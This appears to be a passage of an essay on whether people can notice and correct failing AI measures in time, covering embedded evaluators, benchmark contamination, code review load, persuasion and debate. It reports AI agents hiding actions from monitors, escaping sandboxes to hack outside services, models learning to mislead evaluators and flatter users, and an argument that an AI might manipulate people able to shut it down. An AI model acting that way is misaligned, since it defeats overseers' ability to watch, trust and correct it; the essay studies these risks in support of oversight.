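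Anthropic's pledge earlier in September went further, offering outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's position resembles that of the Chinese monitoring firms that won other contracts from the cities they monitored, although nobody has shown that its ties to Anthropic have affected its work.

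These accounts do not describe METR as a business partner, and Anthropic gave it employee-level access in October. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* pointed out that METR's team has six people, while large banks get teams of resident examiners. A team of that size will have to choose what to examine, so its findings will provide little evidence about the parts of the company it doesn't reach.

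Control over publication matters as much as payment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited sources who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports.

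OpenAI signed its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, which bears directly on OpenAI's report of less reliable monitoring. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

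An earlier pilot suggests that such access can expose flaws in monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

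The vulnerability also shows why an auditor needs both kinds of independence. If an agent had exploited it, an auditor who relied on OpenAI's monitoring records would have missed the same actions OpenAI missed, no matter how honest the auditor was or who paid for the audit. The two researchers found the flaw because they could examine the monitoring system itself.

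## Whether people can still notice and correct in time

Until METR and Redwood found that vulnerability, any agent that came across it could have used it. A weakness in a metric likewise does damage until somebody notices and repairs it. Slow optimizers protected older metrics by giving people time to do both, but that time helped only if somebody had the judgment to see the problem and the authority to act. The last two conditions, slow optimizers and human judgment able to overrule the number, therefore depend heavily on each other.

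### Attempts between revisions

An optimizer's speed matters mainly because it determines how many attempts the optimizer makes before people revise the measure. If it makes *v* scored attempts a day and people revise the measure every *T* days, it makes *N* = *vT* attempts between revisions. If each attempt has a small, independent chance *h* of finding a loophole, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*.

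Suppose one attempt in 10,000 would find a certain loophole. A clerk who tries something new every week makes about 50 attempts between yearly reviews, and has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. A training process that scores a million attempts in a week is practically certain to find it. To limit that process to 50 attempts between revisions, people would have to revise the measure every 30 seconds. Enough slow optimizers can also find the loophole, since a thousand clerks who share what they learn would probably do so within a few months.

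People can reduce *N* by revising the measure more often or scoring fewer attempts. They can also pause the optimizer. But a system that can reason about how the measure works may need very few attempts to exploit it, which amounts to a larger *h*.

The interval *T* includes the time people take to notice a problem and fix it. If an optimizer finds a loophole in the first hour, the measure is misleading for almost all of that interval. AI can also shorten *T*, and if repair speeds up as much as the search does, *N* stays the same.

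### How long coding benchmarks lasted

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, show how quickly a measure now stops being useful and people replace it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 faults from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a fault and writes a fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the repaired program passes all of them. To build the set, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. It published the benchmark in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

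One fault made scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 59.4 per cent of them, flaws in the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. One problem's tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly have scored above 84 per cent. The best score had already reached 80.9 per cent.

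The other fault, which made scores too high, was that the problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, including one each from Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, passing the tests required a parameter that wasn't clearly specified in the description, and the model's chain of thought included the Django version that had introduced it.

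A model that has seen the answers can score higher without being more skilled, which counts as gaming even if nobody intended it. The faulty tests made this problem worse, because a model that had seen the answer could pass a test that an equally skilled model without that exposure would fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best pass rate on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. OpenAI retracted the recommendation on 8 July, four and a half months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026).

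Some of the broken tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass, but most had faults that would reject good work. By the engineers' count, about 25 per cent of all tasks had a main fault other than weak tests. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the 80.3 per cent score could not have been earned honestly. Either many of those tasks were hard but passable, or some models had information that was not in their instructions. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro in February, though much less than in the older benchmark.

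The first benchmark lasted 18 months and the second less than five, perhaps partly because OpenAI had learned what to look for. Both had faulty tests from the beginning, so the shorter lifetime isn't necessarily a sign that AI is making measures unreliable faster. OpenAI audited the first benchmark after progress had slowed, because it wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures. If the score had kept rising smoothly for the wrong reasons, OpenAI would have had less cause to check.

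OpenAI also builds some of the models that these benchmarks measure, so it had a conflict of interest in deciding when to retire the benchmarks. The delay is more serious because OpenAI relies on such evaluations for decisions about safety and release, and for several months it had recommended one in which nearly a third of the tasks were broken.

### Two pauses in 2026

The speed of change affects how people respond to harm as well as how much time they have. Clarke thought a faster world would leave fewer chances to spot warning signs and act on them. If change is very fast, the first warning could be fatal. But people could ignore the warnings that very slow change produces, and Clarke suggested they would more likely have felt compelled to act together on climate change if it had done its damage quickly. Clarke was very uncertain overall but leaned towards faster change being worse, because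 institutions move slowly even once they are alarmed.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are an early test of whether people can notice and correct problems in time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did and disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

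OpenAI then acted fairly quickly. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Smaller-scale training continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when it restarted under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

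About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

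The first incident supports Clarke's point that sudden harm prompts action, because a company under heavy competitive pressure stopped profitable work within weeks. But the repairs were incomplete, since another model got out soon after the largest run restarted. The second response was much faster. OpenAI dated the September incident to the 20th, which is 11 days before 1 October, so it seems to have stopped training almost at once.

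The agents that searched for flaws during the second pause also show that AI can speed up repair. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, though this is its own assessment of its defences. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. This suggests that many smaller incidents went unnoticed, or at least unreported, when they happened.

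Both pauses followed break-ins, which are unusually easy to recognize as failures. When a metric gradually loses its meaning, no hacked company raises the alarm, so neither pause shows that people would stop in time in that case.

### More work than people can read

To notice a gradual failure, people have to look closely at what AI produces. Software companies have some of the best records of how closely people look, because programmers usually submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it is added to the shared code.

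In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer publicly set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. After comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, He and colleagues attributed roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI use. They acknowledge that none of their checks measured what the extra code was worth.

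The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company moved much of the work to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Any AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

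If we apply these shares to the growth in volume, people looked at about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that nobody looked at rose about ninefold. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment, and the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

Quality seemed to hold up. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These results are encouraging, but they only reflect faults that somebody noticed. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the gains are probably larger than elsewhere.

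Evidence from public projects is mixed on whether people still review AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, people other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024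 to below 30 per cent.

Programmers disagree about the role of human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that considers human review the bottleneck and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view, and its instructions to AI agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

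### Reviewers can be persuaded

A person who does read the work may still approve it for bad reasons. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using language models that are now old. RLHF is training on human approval, usually through a reward model. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared those judgments with the true answers.

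Training made people approve more answers without making the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading comprehension questions and 18.3 points on programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but they learned, for example, to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

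A reviewer whose load has doubled may have less time for each decision, much like Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Training on the approval of hurried reviewers could teach a model to produce work that passes a quick check. Neither study tested this combination. However, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging, so reviewers were not simply rushing them through.

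Newer models can also persuade people more effectively than skilled human debaters can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could earn cash prizes. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

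The AI systems' advantage over the debaters came largely from speed. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with the limit and about 37 without it.

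The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought the other side had lied.

These participants were giving opinions on policy, not checking anyone's work. They had no right answer to find and nothing at stake, so the experiment doesn't show that AI could talk an auditor out of a correct finding. Among those the researchers contacted again after a median of ten months, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. A second look much later might undo some persuasion, but someone approving a payment or a piece of software usually decides straight away.

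### When testers were uneasy

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' unease to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update.

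The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People often like flattery, so the ratings rewarded it. The trial then measured success partly by whether users liked the result, so neither the ratings nor the trial was a reliable check for flattery, which the testers could still notice.

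OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because the flattery was obvious and many users complained. A subtler change, such as a model that agreed slightly too often with people's medical theories, could have lasted much longer. The testers had noticed the problem before the release, but their observations could not stop it.

OpenAI said it would now let qualitative concerns block a release even when the numbers looked good. Human judgment can then overrule the numbers, as long as the people applying the rule are willing to delay a popular product.

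### What could give people more time

#### Help from AI reviewers

If AI produces more work than people can check, AI could help check it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison between AI-assisted and human review. An automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. In the categories the agents flagged, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74 per cent of cases.

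That helps, but the engineers and the agents differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. An AI checker that overlooks lenient tests would help least where a model can most easily score without doing the work. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the first filter had cleared, so the audit can't show how many faults both missed. AI reviewers may also make the same errors as the AI systems that wrote the work.

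*Debate* is meant to compensate for the reviewer's weakness. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 per cent correctly after a debate and 60 per cent without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76 per cent after a debate and 48 per cent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, perhaps because each debater had an opponent who could expose a false claim.

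Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study faced only one persuader, so the results don't contradict this. But the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. Many important decisions have no such text to check claims against, and two debaters who produce dozens of claims a minute could overwhelm a judge. Khan and colleagues' experiments are also from 2024 and don't show whether debate would still help judges against much more capable systems.

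#### Smaller releases and slower change

A *staged release* gives a new system to a small group first, so that people can notice problems before many others are affected. This helps only if the first group's experience reveals the problem. GPT-4o's trial didn't reveal that the system flattered people too much, because the users liked being flattered. Rare problems are also easy to miss. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 50,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations will miss it about 82 per cent of the time. Problems that build up over months, such as dependence on a chatbot's advice, won't appear in a week-long trial.

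OpenAI did something similar with training in August, running smaller experiments to test its safeguards before restarting the largest run. A research model still escaped in September. We can't tell how many other escapes the precaution prevented.

Another option is to limit how fast a system may act or change things, which directly reduces *N*. The clearest evidence comes from the persuasion experiment, where slowing AI to human speed removed its advantage over the best human persuaders. An institution could apply this to reviews, for example by limiting how much an AI agent may write in defence of its work. None of these studies tested whether that makes reviewers more accurate.

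Such limits greatly reduce growth in output. If He and colleagues' company had kept each reviewer's load at its old level, its output could have grown only 1.5-fold instead of 3.1-fold, losing about three quarters of the growth. A company that accepts this while its rivals don't may lose customers, so a limit would probably need to apply to a whole industry. He and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a compromise that would reduce growth less, in which companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review, decide beforehand which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

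#### Someone who can say no

Warnings don't help if nobody can act on them while the scores look good. The people with the power to stop a system should therefore be able to do so without first showing a bad score, and their pay and promotion shouldn't depend on the system scoring well.

OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop, but OpenAI made that decision itself, with its own models at stake. Companies can also reverse commitments to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, then rolled back the promise in February 2026.

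A very capable AI system might also try to influence the people who can stop it. In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Clark (2026) argues that caring about people's welfare wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a system aims to maximize the total welfare of a million people, ten of whom can shut it down. Manipulating those ten reduces total welfare by at most one part in 100,000, even if it ruins their lives. If removing the risk of a shutdown would raise expected total welfare by 1 per cent, the system does better by manipulating them. Under Clark's assumptions, this would stop being true only if at least 1 per cent of the population, or 10,000 people, could shut it down.

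Clark's argument applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. A system that is unsure whether it has the right goal has a reason to welcome correction, because the person who stops it may know something it doesn't. Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how common settled goals are in practice. The argument is still a reason not to leave the decision to stop a system to a few people it talks to every day. A larger group would be harder to manipulate but would probably take longer to decide, and nobody has tested how large a group could still stop a fast system in time.
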